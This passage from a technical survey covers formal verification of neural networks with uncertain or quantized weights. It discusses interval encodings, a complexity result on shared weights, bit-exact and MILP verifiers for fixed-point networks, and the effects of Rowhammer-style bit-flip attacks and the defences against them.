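The encoding can also cover several bit flips at once. A single flip can set the weight between x₂ and h₁ to 0.5, −0.1, −0.4 or −0.7. The interval from −0.7 to 0.5 contains all of these values, and the smallest margin over the interval and the input region is 0.08. One exact calculation therefore proves all four flips harmless, though it needs one extra ReLU variable because h₁ can now become active. In other cases, the interval for a hidden weight could contain a harmful value even though every flip is harmless. This cannot happen with a single uncertain weight in the output layer if flips can produce both ends of its interval. For each input, the difference between two scores is linear in that weight, so it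 is smallest at one end.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal wanted to verify a large network with fixed weights, not to model imprecise hardware. They merged its neurons to form a smaller network whose weights are intervals. A merged neuron represents the average of the originals, so its outgoing weights must be multiplied by the number of neurons merged. For example, if two neurons are merged, the two neurons they feed are also merged, and the weights between the pairs are 7, 8, 10 and 11, the new connection gets the interval from 14 to 22, twice the lowest weight to twice the highest. The interval from 7 to 11 would be unsound. In their small counterexample, the original network outputs 2, but the merged network without the doubling outputs only 1.

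Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Solving time rose steeply with the number of merged nodes, and the solver Gurobi did not return an answer for the network without merging. That network has fixed weights, so interval weights cannot explain the failure. The cause may be the size of M, which they suggest estimating from the norms of the weight matrices. This estimate is much cruder than the neuron-by-neuron bounds of Tjeng and colleagues. With only two groups of merged neurons, the upper bound on the output varied by a factor of two depending on which neurons were grouped together. The experiments do not show how large a network with real device tolerances the encoding can handle.

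### Interval weights that act more than once

The interval rule loses precision when one uncertain weight acts on several connections. Suppose a weight w between −1 and 1 multiplies two activations h₁ and h₂, both equal to 1, and a later neuron subtracts one product from the other. The difference, w·h₁ − w·h₂, is 0 for every w. But the rule gives each product its own range from −1 to 1, so the program allows a difference as large as 2, as if w were 1 on one connection and −1 on the other.

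The program remains sound but is no longer complete. To make it exact, one would have to require that both products come from the same weight. If p₁ = w·h₁ and p₂ = w·h₂, then

p₁·h₂ = p₂·h₁,

and this equation again multiplies unknowns. There is no such problem if the activations are known numbers, as they are for a single input and changes in one layer, because w can then stay in the program as an ordinary variable.

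In a convolutional layer, a filter weight that acts at every position of a 28 × 28 image has 784 connections, and the interval rule would treat them as 784 independent weights. The same problem can arise without weight sharing if the errors in different weights are linked. An MILP can express the link as a linear equation only if the weights are variables, but then the encoding again contains products of weights and unknown activations.

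### Wurm's theorem

Better linear constraints are unlikely to remove this obstacle. Wurm proves that, with shared interval weights, deciding whether some permitted weights and some permitted input together produce an unsafe output is complete for the complexity class ∃ℝ.

The class ∃ℝ is named after the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a given formula built from polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". A problem belongs to ∃ℝ if a polynomial-time procedure can translate it into this one. It is complete for ∃ℝ if, in addition, every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time.

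A better-known class, NP, contains the problems whose "yes" answers all have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether an MILP has a solution is NP-complete. Every problem in NP is also in ∃ℝ, since the equation x·(x − 1) = 0 forces a real number to be 0 or 1. Researchers generally expect ∃ℝ to be larger than NP, but nobody has proved it. If it is, no polynomial-time translation can turn every instance of the fault question into an equivalent MILP. Wurm concludes that no MILP encoding of polynomial size exists unless ∃ℝ = NP.

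That the question belongs to ∃ℝ is easy to see. One real variable for each uncertain weight and each neuron turns the network into a list of polynomial equations, plus a choice between two cases at each ReLU. The harder direction is to show that networks can express every problem in the class. Wurm starts from a restricted problem that other researchers had already proved complete. It has unknowns ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on, each confined to a given interval between 1/2 and 2, and only two kinds of equation:

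ξ_a + ξ_b = ξ_c and ξ_a · ξ_b = 1.

He then builds a network whose only input is fixed at 1:

- For each unknown ξ_i, a connection from the input to a neuron v_i carries a weight with the same interval. The value of v_i is therefore the weight itself.
- For each sum, the definition of an unsafe output includes the linear equation v_a + v_b = v_c.
- For each product, a new weight q acts on two connections. One leads from v_a to a neuron m, so m = q·v_a, and the other leads from the input to a neuron o, so o = q. An unsafe output must satisfy o = v_b and m = 1. The first equation makes q equal to ξ_b, and the second then says that ξ_a·ξ_b = 1.

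The network can produce an unsafe output exactly when the equations have a solution. Only the weight q is used twice, and no further uses are needed. The second use allows the output condition to compare q with another weight.

Mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs) with rational coefficients cannot describe every set of harmful weights. For example, the equations ξ_b + ξ_b = ξ_a and ξ_a·ξ_b = 1, with ξ_a between 1.4 and 1.5 and ξ_b between 0.7 and 0.75, have only the solution ξ_a = √2 and ξ_b = 1/√2. The corresponding network has three uncertain weights and is unsafe only when they have exactly these irrational values. An MILP with rational coefficients that has a solution always has a rational one, so it cannot describe this set.

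The construction contains no ReLUs, because each neuron outputs its sum. With fixed weights, such a network computes an affine function, and solving one linear program determines whether it can reach an unsafe output. The hardness therefore comes entirely from multiplying weights by activations. Adding ReLUs would change nothing, because all values in the construction are positive. For ReLU networks, Wurm also proves that the certifier's question, whether every permitted weight and input is safe, is complete for ∀ℝ, the class of problems whose complements are in ∃ℝ.

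The theorem still holds under narrow tolerances, even if no weight in a network with P parameters may move by more than 1/P^c, for any fixed positive c. It concerns the hardest cases as networks grow, and does not imply that any particular chip is hard to verify. Verification with fixed weights is also NP-hard, yet Tjeng and colleagues solved large instances of it.

Wurm's paper is a preprint dated 25 September 2026. He discloses that a large language model proposed some of the formalisations and drafted some of the arguments, and says he checked every proof. The reduction above is short and uses only elementary steps.

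Verifying a fixed network remains hard even when its weights contain random errors. As Wurm summarises it, Soltanalian's *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) considers ordinary verification of a network after random noise has been added once to every weight and bias. It shows that no sound and complete verifier can run in polynomial time on average over the noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently. Wurm's own result is about verifying all the chips within a tolerance rather than a single noisy chip.

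### The case that Wurm leaves open

Wurm's proof needs a weight that acts twice. He lists as an open problem whether the fault question remains ∃ℝ-hard when each uncertain weight has its own interval and acts on only one connection. He remarks that such networks seem to express interval constraints instead of products. The interval rule supports this remark and appears to settle the question. The following derivation does not come from any published source and has had no outside review.

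If a ReLU network of this kind has a fault, the sign of each network input and the status of each neuron, active or inactive, serve as a certificate. Once these are known, the interval rule gives linear bounds for every product, and every ReLU is either 0 or equal to its sum. Checking the certificate then means solving a linear program whose variables are the inputs, the activations and the products, which takes polynomial time. Dividing each product by its activation recovers a permitted weight, and where the activation is 0, any permitted weight will do. Each weight appears in only one product, so these divisions cannot give it conflicting values.

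The certificate is short and quick to check, so the problem is in NP. The problem is also NP-complete, because it includes the fault question for fixed weights, which is NP-complete. It can therefore be ∃ℝ-hard only if ∃ℝ = NP. For networks without ReLUs, the certificate lists the sign of every neuron's value instead. The problem is again in NP, but this argument does not show whether it is NP-hard.

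The problem also stays in NP when the weights can take only finitely many values, because the certificate can include the harmful weights. For ReLU networks, the cases compare as follows.

| Permitted values of each uncertain weight | Connections that use it | Is there a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| One (fixed weights) | Any number | NP-complete |
| Finitely many | Any number | NP-complete |
| An interval | One | NP-complete, by the derivation above |
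| An interval | Two or more | ∃ℝ-complete, by Wurm's theorem |

Wurm also asks how hard the problem is when only one parameter is uncertain. The derivation covers a single interval weight that acts on one connection, but it covers a single filter weight in a convolutional layer only if that weight has finitely many values, as it does after a bit flip.

Wurm finds a similar divide for repair, the problem of deciding whether changing a few parameters can make an unsafe network safe on all permitted inputs. If the new values must come from a finite grid, the problem is in the polynomial hierarchy, a family of complexity classes built on NP. If they can be any real numbers in a permitted range, his upper bound is a class one level above ∃ℝ. Searching over real numbers and rounding the result is therefore a different problem from searching the grid.

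### Shared weights with a small error

Wurm's theorem rules out compact MILPs that are always exact, but not close approximations. Wurm names branch and bound over weight intervals as one incomplete alternative. Splitting the interval of w from the earlier example into N equal parts and treating each separately reduces the false difference from 2 to 2/N. However, the number of combinations of parts grows exponentially with the number of shared weights.

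Binary variables can represent the parts more compactly. This construction combines the exact encodings for finite values and for intervals, and it does not come from Wurm. Write the shared weight as

w = l + (u − l) · (δ₁/2 + δ₂/4 + … + δ_K/2^K + r),

where each δ is 0 or 1 and the remainder r lies between 0 and 1/2^K. All connections use the same δ variables, and the products of these with the activations are exact. Only the remainder gets a separate interval on each connection. In the example, the false difference falls to 2/2^K, or about 0.002 with ten binary variables, and every further variable halves it.

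The resulting program is sound because it contains every true behaviour. It can fail to prove a safe property only when the smallest margin is so close to zero that the remaining error matters. This does not contradict Wurm's theorem, because his networks become unsafe only when several equations hold exactly, and an approximation cannot distinguish exact equality from a very near miss. That distinction matters little to an engineer who wants a clear margin of safety on every chip.

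The size of the program is a more serious problem. Later layers may amplify the error, and offsetting a thousandfold amplification requires about ten more binary variables for each shared weight. Each binary variable needs its own product on every connection that uses the weight, so one filter weight with 784 connections and ten binary variables adds 7,840 products to the program.

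## Verifying a network after quantization

Quantization is a deliberate change to a network's parameters, and every stored integer is known after rounding. A verifier can therefore treat the quantized network as a new network with fixed weights and check whether it is robust to changes in the input. It can also check how much the scores of the original and quantized networks can differ on the same input. Radius and interval methods check more broadly whether every network within half a quantization step of the original behaves correctly, without using the actual integers.

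For the small network, all three questions have a favourable answer when both inputs lie between 0.8 and 1.2:

- The four-bit network has a margin of at least 0.114, as DeepPoly showed.
- Quantization raises the score of class 2 by at most 0.069 and does not change the score of class 1.
- If each weight of the unrounded network may move by up to half a step and the biases stay at zero, the margin is at least 0.041.

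In other networks, the answers can differ. For example, two networks with nearly equal scores can give different predictions if the margin is small.

All three calculations assume real arithmetic, so they can be wrong for a chip that computes with integers throughout.

### When the activations are integers too

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) cites Tesla's self-driving chip, which stores both a network's weights and its data as 8-bit integers. Integer arithmetic uses much less energy than floating-point arithmetic. In the usual fixed-point format, an integer n stands for n/2^F, where F is the number of fractional bits. The product of two such numbers has 2F fractional bits, so after summing a neuron's products the chip divides by 2^F and rounds. It then clips the result, replacing any value outside the range it can store with the nearest value inside. If that range starts at 0, clipping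 also applies the ReLU.

Suppose the small network rounds its hidden values and scores to the nearest multiple of 1/4. On the input (0.8, 0.8), h₂ is 0.8 and rounds to 0.75. The score of class 2 is then −0.75/7, or about −0.107, which rounds to 0. Both scores are 0, so class 1 no longer has the higher score, even though DeepPoly proved a margin of 0.114 for the same stored weights. On (1, 1), the score of class 2 is −0.143, which rounds to −0.25, so class 1 still has the higher score.

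The outcome also depends on the rounding rule, even when the stored integers and the number of bits stay the same. A chip that always rounds down turns every negative score into −0.25 or less, so class 1 wins on the whole region. A chip that rounds towards zero turns the score of class 2 into 0 on the whole region, so every input gives a tie.

In the example that Zhang, Song and Sun use to define their problem, quantizing only the weights changes the scores by at most 0.044. Quantizing the activations as well raises this maximum to 0.067. Methods that assume real-valued activations would not account for this increase.

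Rounded activations also complicate exact verification. An unstable ReLU needs only one binary choice, but a fixed-point neuron with an 8-bit output computes a step function with up to 256 levels. Verifiers for quantized networks therefore encode the rounding operation instead of listing the steps.

### Encoding the arithmetic bit by bit

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, introduced the first complete verifier for networks with several bits per weight. For a neuron with stored weights w_j, stored bias b and integer inputs x_j, they encode the computation

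output = clip(b + round(Σ w_j·x_j / 2^F), 0, N·2^F),

where N is the largest activation the network allows. They write this as a formula over bit vectors, which are strings of bits with a fixed length, and add the condition that another class scores higher than the correct one. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver then searches for input bits that satisfy the formula. If there are none, the prediction is robust on any device that performs exactly these operations.

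That condition is easy to get wrong. Giacobbe and colleagues say they round towards zero, but they implement the rounding as an arithmetic right shift, which rounds down, so −3.5 becomes −4 instead of −3. If the chip uses the same shift, the verifier is still correct, and the error is only in the description.

The order of the additions greatly affects the solver's running time. A sum over the 784 pixels of a digit image is a chain of 783 additions if the formula adds one product at a time, but a tree only ten levels deep if it adds them in pairs. Both give the same result, but on a classifier with 890 neurons and 6-bit numbers, the median time per image was 3 hours 25 minutes with the chain and 18 minutes with the tree. With more bits, the chain exceeded the 16-hour limit every time.

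Giacobbe and colleagues used the tree to test 300 images, allowing each pixel to change by one or two grey levels. They also verified the original network in real arithmetic. The accuracy and robustness figures below cover the 244 images on which every method finished. The last column gives the share of images that were robust in real arithmetic but not after quantization.

| Bits | Median time | Accuracy | Robust | Robustness lost |
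|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 min | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% |
| 7 | 1 h 29 min | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% |
| 8 | 3 h 41 min | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% |
| 9 | 5 h 34 min | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 8 h 58 min | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% |

At least 21 of the 25 percentage points at six bits come from images that the six-bit network misclassifies with no change to the pixels. It misclassifies 26.6 per cent of the images this way, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the problem. At nine and ten bits, 0.4 per cent is a single image. A proof in real arithmetic was therefore nearly always right about this classifier when it had enough bits, but was not guaranteed to be.

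Testing for attacks does not guarantee robustness either, since a standard gradient-based search missed about a tenth of the images on which the 7-bit network was vulnerable.

### More bits do not always help

Giacobbe and colleagues showed that a network robust at six bits is not necessarily robust at eight, even though eight bits are closer to the original. This happens because rounding errors do not shrink steadily as bits are added. For example, 5/16, or 0.3125, rounds to 0.5 with one fractional bit, to 0.25 with two and to 0.375 with three. A test that requires the value to exceed 0.3 therefore passes with one bit, fails with two and passes again with three.

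They built a seven-neuron network that behaves in the same way. For the input 1.5 and changes of up to 1, the versions with one and three fractional bits are robust, but the version with two misclassifies 2.5. For the input 4.5 and changes of up to 2, only the version with two fractional bits is robust. Whether a network is robust at one bit-width therefore does not determine whether it is robust at a higher or lower one.

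The same thing happened to individual images in the digit experiment. Some were robust at seven bits but vulnerable at nine and ten, although the overall share of robust images never fell as the number of bits rose. A proof of robustness for a particular input at one bit-width therefore cannot be reused at another, even a higher one.

Bit-exact encodings can express other properties too. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores, and placed two copies of it in one formula to compare students who differ only in gender. The predictions for two such students could differ by up to 15 points with ten-bit quantization and up to 21 with six-bit. The larger gap was not visible in the average test error, which stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points.

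### Faster solving, and what makes the problem hard

The verifier of Giacobbe and colleagues reached its limit quickly. On a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, it worked at six bits, but every instance with seven or more bits timed out. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, made three changes to the encoding:

- Interval arithmetic first bounds every neuron's sum. If a neuron can never reach one of its clipping limits, the formula leaves out that case.
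- The same bounds determine how many bits each intermediate sum needs, so the formula does not reserve more.
- If one neuron's output has to be multiplied by both 3 and 6, the formula computes the first product and shifts it by one bit to get the second.

They tested the new encoding on a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters. When each pixel could change by one grey level, the new encoding solved all 99 instances and the old one solved 92. At four grey levels, the new encoding solved 54 of 97 instances and the old one solved one. The median time over the solved instances fell from 2,798 seconds to 5 seconds.

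Nearly all of this improvement comes from the interval bounds. The full method solved 318 digit instances across the four radii. It solved only 88 without the simplified clipping, but 316 without the shared multiplications and 315 without the shorter sums. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that sharing multiplications and shortening sums make the solver's quick initial search less effective, because they tie more variables together.

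They also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if a bit-vector formula specifies the required output. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes NP, and researchers expect it to be larger. The proof translates quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for every a there is a b", into networks. If a formula has k variables under "for every", each neuron holds 2^k bits, one for each combination of those variables' values, so a single neuron can store a truth table.

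The description of such a network is short even though its neurons are exponentially wide, because it gives each bit-width as a binary number, and writing 2^k takes only k + 1 digits. Henzinger and colleagues offer the theorem as a partial explanation of why verifiers for quantized networks lag behind those for real-valued ones, but it has little bearing on 8-bit hardware. If the width is fixed, a harmful input is a short certificate that can be checked by running the network once, so the problem is in NP, as it is with real-valued weights. For widths written in binary, Henzinger and colleagues left open where the problem's complexity lies between PSPACE and NEXP, the class in which certificates may be exponentially long.

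### Integer constraints instead of bits

A mixed-integer program can describe the same arithmetic without splitting numbers into bits. The usual encoding for fixed weights already covers the sums, and its binary variables can also express clipping, so only the rounding is new. Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, encode rounding down with an integer variable r and two constraints. If v is the value after division by 2^F, then

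v − c ≤ r ≤ v, where 1 − 2^(−F) ≤ c < 1.

For example, shifting 55 by two places gives 13.75. With c = 0.75, r must lie between 13 and 13.75, so the only possible integer is 13. The lower limit on c works because the fractional part of v is a multiple of 2^(−F) and so cannot exceed 1 − 2^(−F).

A verifier must model the chip's clipping as exactly as its rounding. The paper's general formula correctly gives an 8-bit number the range −128 to 127, but the worked examples clip at −256 and 255. A verifier that used the wider range would allow values that an 8-bit register cannot hold, so its proofs would not apply to the chip.

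Mistry and colleagues compared their mixed-integer program with an earlier bit-vector encoding on four digit classifiers, the largest with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The single-threaded version solved 290 of 315 problems, and the eight-thread version solved all of them. The bit-vector solver timed out or ran out of memory on every one. They also tested their program on the two classifiers from Henzinger and colleagues' experiments and solved all 800 instances, while the improved bit-vector encoding had timed out on 288. On average, the mixed-integer program was 15 times as fast on digits and 8.5 times as fast on images of clothing, although the two setups were not identical.

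Increasing the number of bits also adds less computation for a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) than for a bit-vector formula. The bit-vector formula grows with every added bit, whereas an MILP solver always stores each variable as a 64-bit floating-point number, so only the variable's range changes.

The single-threaded program had no clear advantage on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. It timed out on 40 instances, while the bit-vector solver timed out on only five. The program was on average 2.5 times as fast as the solver, but this average excludes instances that timed out. Mistry and colleagues suspect that the program's search got stuck in the wrong part of the search space, since running several differently configured searches in parallel halved its timeouts.

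*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a purely integer encoding that describes each neuron as a staircase function with at most four constraints. On classifiers with 858 to 894 neurons and 4 to 10 bits, it was about a hundred times as fast as Henzinger and colleagues' verifier. The networks came from quantization-aware training, which imitates rounding during training so that the network adapts to it, whereas Giacobbe and colleagues had rounded a network only after training it. With quantization-aware training, more bits made the networks much more robust, even though accuracy barely changed.

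### Verifying the scheme that PyTorch uses

The encodings so far assume that the integer 0 stands for the number 0 and that steps are powers of two. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a more flexible scheme. It stores a number a as the integer round(a/s + z), where s is any positive scale and z, the zero point, is the integer that stands for 0. This suits activations whose range is not symmetric around zero. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, encode this scheme directly. A neuron with integer inputs x_j and stored weights w_j computes

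v = z_y + (s_w·s_x/s_y) · Σ (w_j − z_w)·(x_j − z_x) + b,

then rounds v to the nearest integer and clips it. The subscripts w, x and y mark the scales and zero points of the weights, inputs and outputs. All of these are constants after quantization, so v is linear in the inputs. The rounded value r satisfies

r − v ≤ 0.5 and v − r ≤ 0.5 − ε,

where ε is a constant small enough to exclude no genuine value. These constraints send 2.5 to 3, so the encoding is exact only for hardware that rounds halves upwards.

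Their tool, EQV, tries two cheaper methods before relying on the integer solver alone. One is a gradient-based search for counterexamples. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would leave such a search with no direction to follow, so EQV computes the rounded values as usual but treats the slope as 1. The other method computes bounds on every neuron. Because existing verifiers already handle ReLUs well, EQV expresses clipping to the range from lb to ub with two of them:

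clip(v) = ub − max(0, ub − max(v, lb)).

If the bounds do not settle the question, they still tell the integer solver which neurons are always active or always inactive.

The table shows how many of 100 digit images EQV labelled robust, unsafe or unknown, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. The largest change allowed to any pixel is r. The first row adds up to 98, presumably because the network misclassifies the other two images.

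| Hidden layers | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 12 | r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 96 / 2 / 0 | 89 / 9 / 0 | 62 / 28 / 8 | 33 / 57 / 8 |
| 2 × 100 | 95 / 2 / 3 | 79 / 5 / 16 | 36 / 27 / 37 | 7 / 59 / 34 |
| 2 × 256 | 90 / 2 / 8 | 41 / 8 / 51 | 6 / 22 / 72 | 1 / 50 / 49 |
| 2 × 512 | 88 / 1 / 11 | 16 / 2 / 82 | 1 / 7 / 92 | 0 / 22 / 78 |

The largest of these networks has about 670,000 parameters. At r = 4, EQV settles most of its images, but at r = 8 it leaves 82 per cent unknown. Most answers come from the bounds at small radii and from the search for counterexamples at large ones. The hardest cases lie in between, near the largest radius at which an image is still safe. Running the solver with 20 threads helped little, improving results by less than 10 per cent.

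On the network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and r = 4, EQV took 104 seconds for all 100 images, and the integer solver alone took 332. QVIP took 11,751 seconds, even with a limit of 300 seconds per image, which 30 images reached. Huang and colleagues offer the comparison with QVIP only as a reference, because QVIP does not support PyTorch's scheme and ran on a network with somewhat different weights.

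### How far the scores can move

If a network has already passed verification, its owner may prefer to prove that quantization hardly changes its outputs. QEBVerif, a tool by Zhang, Song and Sun, can prove this by checking whether the scores of the original and quantized networks differ by less than a chosen limit ε on every input in a given region.

The obvious method is to bound each network's scores separately and subtract the bounds, but this can overestimate the change. In the small network, with both inputs between 0.8 and 1.2, the score of class 2 lies between −0.24 and −0.16 before quantization, and between about −0.171 and −0.114 after it. Subtracting these ranges shows only that the score rises by at most 0.126. The true rise is (0.2 − 1/7)·h₂, which is at most 0.069, because both networks receive the same input and compute the same h₂. Separate bounds ignore this and allow the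 original network's score on one input to be compared with the quantized network's score on another.

QEBVerif keeps the connection between the two networks by bounding the difference between them layer by layer. An ordinary ReLU has the same three cases as in DeepPoly, while a quantized neuron has six because it also has an upper clipping limit, so QEBVerif needs a sound rule for each of 18 combinations. If the resulting bounds are too loose to prove that the difference stays within the limit, the tool encodes both networks in one mixed-integer program, which makes the method complete.

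In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the networks had between 310 and 4,890 neurons and used 4 to 10 bits for weights and activations. Directly bounding the difference proved many more cases than subtracting separate bounds, and the mixed-integer program then settled many of the rest. The computed error intervals narrowed as the number of bits increased.

An error bound can extend a robustness proof from the original network to the quantized one. If every score changes by less than ε, the margin falls by less than 2ε, so the quantized network is also robust if the original margin is at least 2ε throughout the region. In the small network, the original margin is at least 0.16 and only the score of class 2 changes, by at most 0.069, so the quantized margin is at least 0.091.

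For classifiers, however, QEBVerif bounds only the change in the score of the predicted class, which is not enough to transfer a proof. In the small network, the score of the predicted class, class 1, does not change, but the margin still shrinks because the score of class 2 rises. One would also have to bound the changes in the other scores, or bound the change in the margin directly.

### Rounding in floating-point networks and in the verifiers

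Floating-point networks also round, but by much less. According to Henzinger and colleagues, Jia and Rinard exploited small numerical differences to construct counterexamples for networks that a verifier had proved robust in real arithmetic. A complete verifier is vulnerable to this because it can certify an input no matter how small its margin is.

Murray tested whether a conservative verifier is safe from rounding errors. The certifier computes a Lipschitz constant L, here a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input, and certifies an input if its margin exceeds L times the allowed change. The certifier usually underestimates robustness because L must hold even where the margin changes fastest, but this slack does not always absorb rounding errors. For three ordinary image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found inputs with false certificates,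 though only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared for changes of up to about 0.009.

At the radii that matter in practice, his search found no false certificate for an unmodified test image on these ordinary networks. But the large cancelling biases that had made 24 of the digit classifier's certificates false made 204 false in a clothing classifier and 370 in a classifier of small colour photographs, or 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of those issued. Both networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Real-arithmetic verification cannot detect these parameter changes, because in real arithmetic the altered network computes almost the same function.

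A larger value of L would not solve the problem. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close, so no finite constant limits the change in output per unit of input. In the fixed-point version of the small network, for example, h₂ starts rounding to 1 instead of 0.75 as it passes 0.875, and the score of class 2 jumps from 0 to −0.25.

Murray therefore keeps the constant for real arithmetic and adds a separate bound on the rounding error that must hold at every input within the allowed distance. The resulting check rejected all the certificates that his counterexamples had refuted. It took milliseconds per input and rejected few correct certificates, except on the colour photographs. There, measuring the network's values in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment recovered most of the correct certificates that had been rejected. A proof assistant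 has checked the theory, but not the Python program that ran the experiments. The method also assumes fixed weights, so each altered network needs new constants and a new error bound.

A verifier's own arithmetic can introduce errors too. Mistry and colleagues recommend c = 1 − 2^(−2B) for B-bit numbers. With ten bits, c is less than 10⁻⁶ below 1, and Gurobi, the solver they use, by default accepts solutions that violate constraints by up to 10⁻⁶. It could therefore accept 12 as the rounded value of 13. This could produce a false counterexample, which running the network would expose, but not a false proof, because the constraints still allow the correct value. Setting c halfway between its two limits would avoid the problem.

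Even test cases with supposedly known answers can depend on a solver's accuracy. To create instances that are only just robust, Troxell and colleagues compute a network's exact robustness radius with an MILP and then choose a slightly smaller one. If the solver overestimates the radius by more than the difference between the two, the instance is wrongly labeled robust.

### A proof for one set of stored integers

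All these verifiers for quantized networks use the stored integers as constants. This keeps the sums linear in a mixed-integer program and the multiplications simple in a bit-vector formula. But a proof then no longer applies once a single stored bit changes. In the small network, the sign flip in the weight from h₂ to y₂ changes the formula for the score of class 2, so a proof that used the old formula doesn't cover the changed network.

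One could verify every altered network separately, as the naive method does with DeepPoly. If the 52,650 parameters of Henzinger and colleagues' digit classifier take six bits each, there are 315,900 possible single-bit flips. Their improved verifier took an average of 90 seconds for each digit instance it solved. At that rate, checking all the flips for one image would take about 11 months, not counting instances that time out.

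A bit-vector formula could instead treat the stored bits as unknowns, as the mixed-integer encoding of bit flips does. Bit-vector logic includes multiplication of two unknowns as a standard operation. Shared parameters would again cause no loss of precision, and the formula would describe the chip's rounding and clipping exactly. In principle, it would give a complete verifier for bit flips in fixed-point networks.

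None of these papers tries this, and it would probably be slow. The solver can multiply by a constant weight such as 6 using two shifts and an addition, but it needs a full multiplier for every connection whose weight bits are unknown. The first layer of the same digit classifier alone has 50,176 connections.

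## Bit-flip defences and what they guarantee

A proof about a quantized network depends on the stored integers, so engineers can try to protect those integers or limit the harm when some of them change. A few of these defences come with proofs, but those proofs are about the contents of memory. The evidence for the other defences is that they withstood particular attacks.

### How much damage a few flips can do

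Radiation flips bits at random, but a program can also flip them deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, the program accesses one row of memory repeatedly and rapidly, which disturbs the charge in nearby rows and changes data that the program has no permission to write. The attacker cannot choose bits freely, because only weak cells flip, and each tends to flip in only one direction. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports eight flips, six from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0.

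Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured the effect of single bit flips on 19 image classifiers with floating-point weights. For eight small digit classifiers, they flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, and tested each altered network on all the validation images. For larger networks, they tested samples. In most of the networks, 40 to 50 per cent of the parameters had a bit that cut accuracy by more than a tenth when flipped alone. Every network had at least one parameter for which the drop in accuracy exceeded 90 per cent.

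The damage comes from flipping exponent bits, which can turn a small weight into an enormous one. If the weight is positive, the resulting large value passes through the ReLU and dominates the later layers, whereas a negative weight usually makes the ReLU output 0, which does little harm. This probably explains why only about half the parameters were vulnerable. The share was 99 per cent in a digit classifier whose activation function lets negative values through.

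Quantized weights cannot grow that much, so random flips have little effect. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, and its accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell by less than one percentage point. But flipping just 13 of the network's 93 million bits, chosen by a gradient-guided search, reduced accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing. There are more than 10⁹³ ways to choose 13 bits from 93 million, so random tests provide almost no information about the worst case.

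*GPUHammer* was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large networks. Lin and colleagues tried four of their flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Two of the flips changed the top exponent bit, multiplying a typical weight by 65,536. At the worst of 50 positions in the network, either of these flips alone reduced accuracy from between 57 and 80 per cent to 0.12 per cent or less. The other two flips changed bits in the fraction and had almost no effect.

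Attacks have since produced far more than eight flips. On the same model of GPU, an NVIDIA A6000, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) raised the rate from 16 flips per gigabyte in 2025 to about 114,000, with error correction switched off. The 8-bit ResNet-18 fills about 12 megabytes. That much memory would contain on average 0.2 bits that can flip at the 2025 rate, and more than a thousand at the 2026 rate.

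Zhang and colleagues allow only one altered parameter in their default perturbation set because, they argue, flipping several useful bits takes a great deal of time and rarely succeeds. The new rates weaken that argument, although the GPUThor experiments show crashes and a takeover of the host computer, not altered weights. An attacker who has taken over the computer can rewrite every weight, but Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude such direct access.

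All the networks in these experiments are image classifiers, so the accuracy figures do not show how a large language model would respond to the same faults.

### Weights that tolerate flips

Quantization is the simplest defence. Hong and colleagues found that quantizing or binarizing the weights of digit classifiers lowered the share of vulnerable parameters from 50 per cent to 1 or 2 per cent. In another network, AlexNet, capping each neuron's output at 6 lowered the share from 47 to 3 per cent.

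Quantization limits how far one flip can move a weight, but the effect on the margin still depends on the rest of the network. The 13 flips in ResNet-18 show that this limit gives little protection against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip. Using fewer bits did not reliably help either. Rakin and colleagues attacked ResNet-20, a smaller network for CIFAR-10 photographs, five times at each bit-width. The attacks reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing after a median of 10 flips with 8-bit weights, 11 with 6-bit weights and 7 with 4-bit weights.

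The attack works mainly by turning small weights into large ones, as the sign flip from −1 to 7 did in the small network. Binarization prevents this by giving all the weights in a layer the same size and storing only their signs, so a flip reverses a weight's sign without enlarging it. Clustering is a looser version that penalises weights during training for their distance from one of two centres, one positive and one negative, so that few remain near zero.

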